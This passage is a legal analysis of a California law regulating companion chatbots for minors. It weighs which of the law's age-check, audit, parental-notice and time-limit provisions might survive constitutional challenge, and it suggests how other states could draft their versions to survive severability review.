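Of the rules on audits, age checks and parental notice, the age rule is the most vulnerable to a legal challenge. It is the only one that directly burdens adults, and its backup method depends on a social media law that companies are likely to challenge again. The audit rule is the next most vulnerable because it is connected to the risk assessment. The parental notice rule is fairly safe, since an operator can choose a direct link to the 988 crisis line instead. The settings that only a parent can change are more vulnerable than the notice rule, because a two-hour limit restricts a child's access to lawful conversation. But a parent can lift the limit, which makes it less restrictive than a ban.

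Letting operators protect everyone instead of checking ages strengthens the age rule but creates a new problem. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the Supreme Court held that a state may not limit adults to reading only what is fit for children. An adult could complain that California makes operators choose between checking her age and treating her as a 14-year-old. The state would have a much better answer if operators could apply the protections only to users who declined a check. Courts often choose a reasonable reading of a statute that avoids a constitutional problem, so a lawsuit might resolve the law's ambiguity on this point by allowing that approach.

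Adam's Law also has a severability clause, which tells courts to keep the rest of the law if they strike down one part. The clause works only if the remaining parts make sense without the missing one.

| If a court struck down | What would probably remain |
|---|---|
| The borrowed SB 976 age standard | The device signal, and the option of protecting everyone |
| The whole age rule | Possibly very little, because other duties depend on it |
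| The risk assessment | Regular audits, but not the early audits that an increased risk triggers |
| One of the fourteen conduct limits | The other thirteen |
| Notice to a parent about a suicide threat | The direct link to 988 |

Losing the whole age rule could badly damage the law, because its definition of an operator depends on that rule. If a court removed the rule, no company would be determining ages under it, so a romance app could argue that the duties on crisis protocols, parental controls and audits no longer applied to anyone. The severability clause might not help, since it can't supply a new definition. A court could instead read the definition to cover companies that know they admit children, but that would bring back a knowledge trigger.

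Another state could protect its version of the law with a small change. It could define an operator as any company that makes a chatbot available to children, and put the duty to check ages in a separate section. A court could then strike down the age checks without releasing companies from their other duties. The change would be especially wise in Oregon, Washington, Hawaii, Idaho and Arizona, because a Ninth Circuit ruling against California would also bind the federal trial courts in those states.
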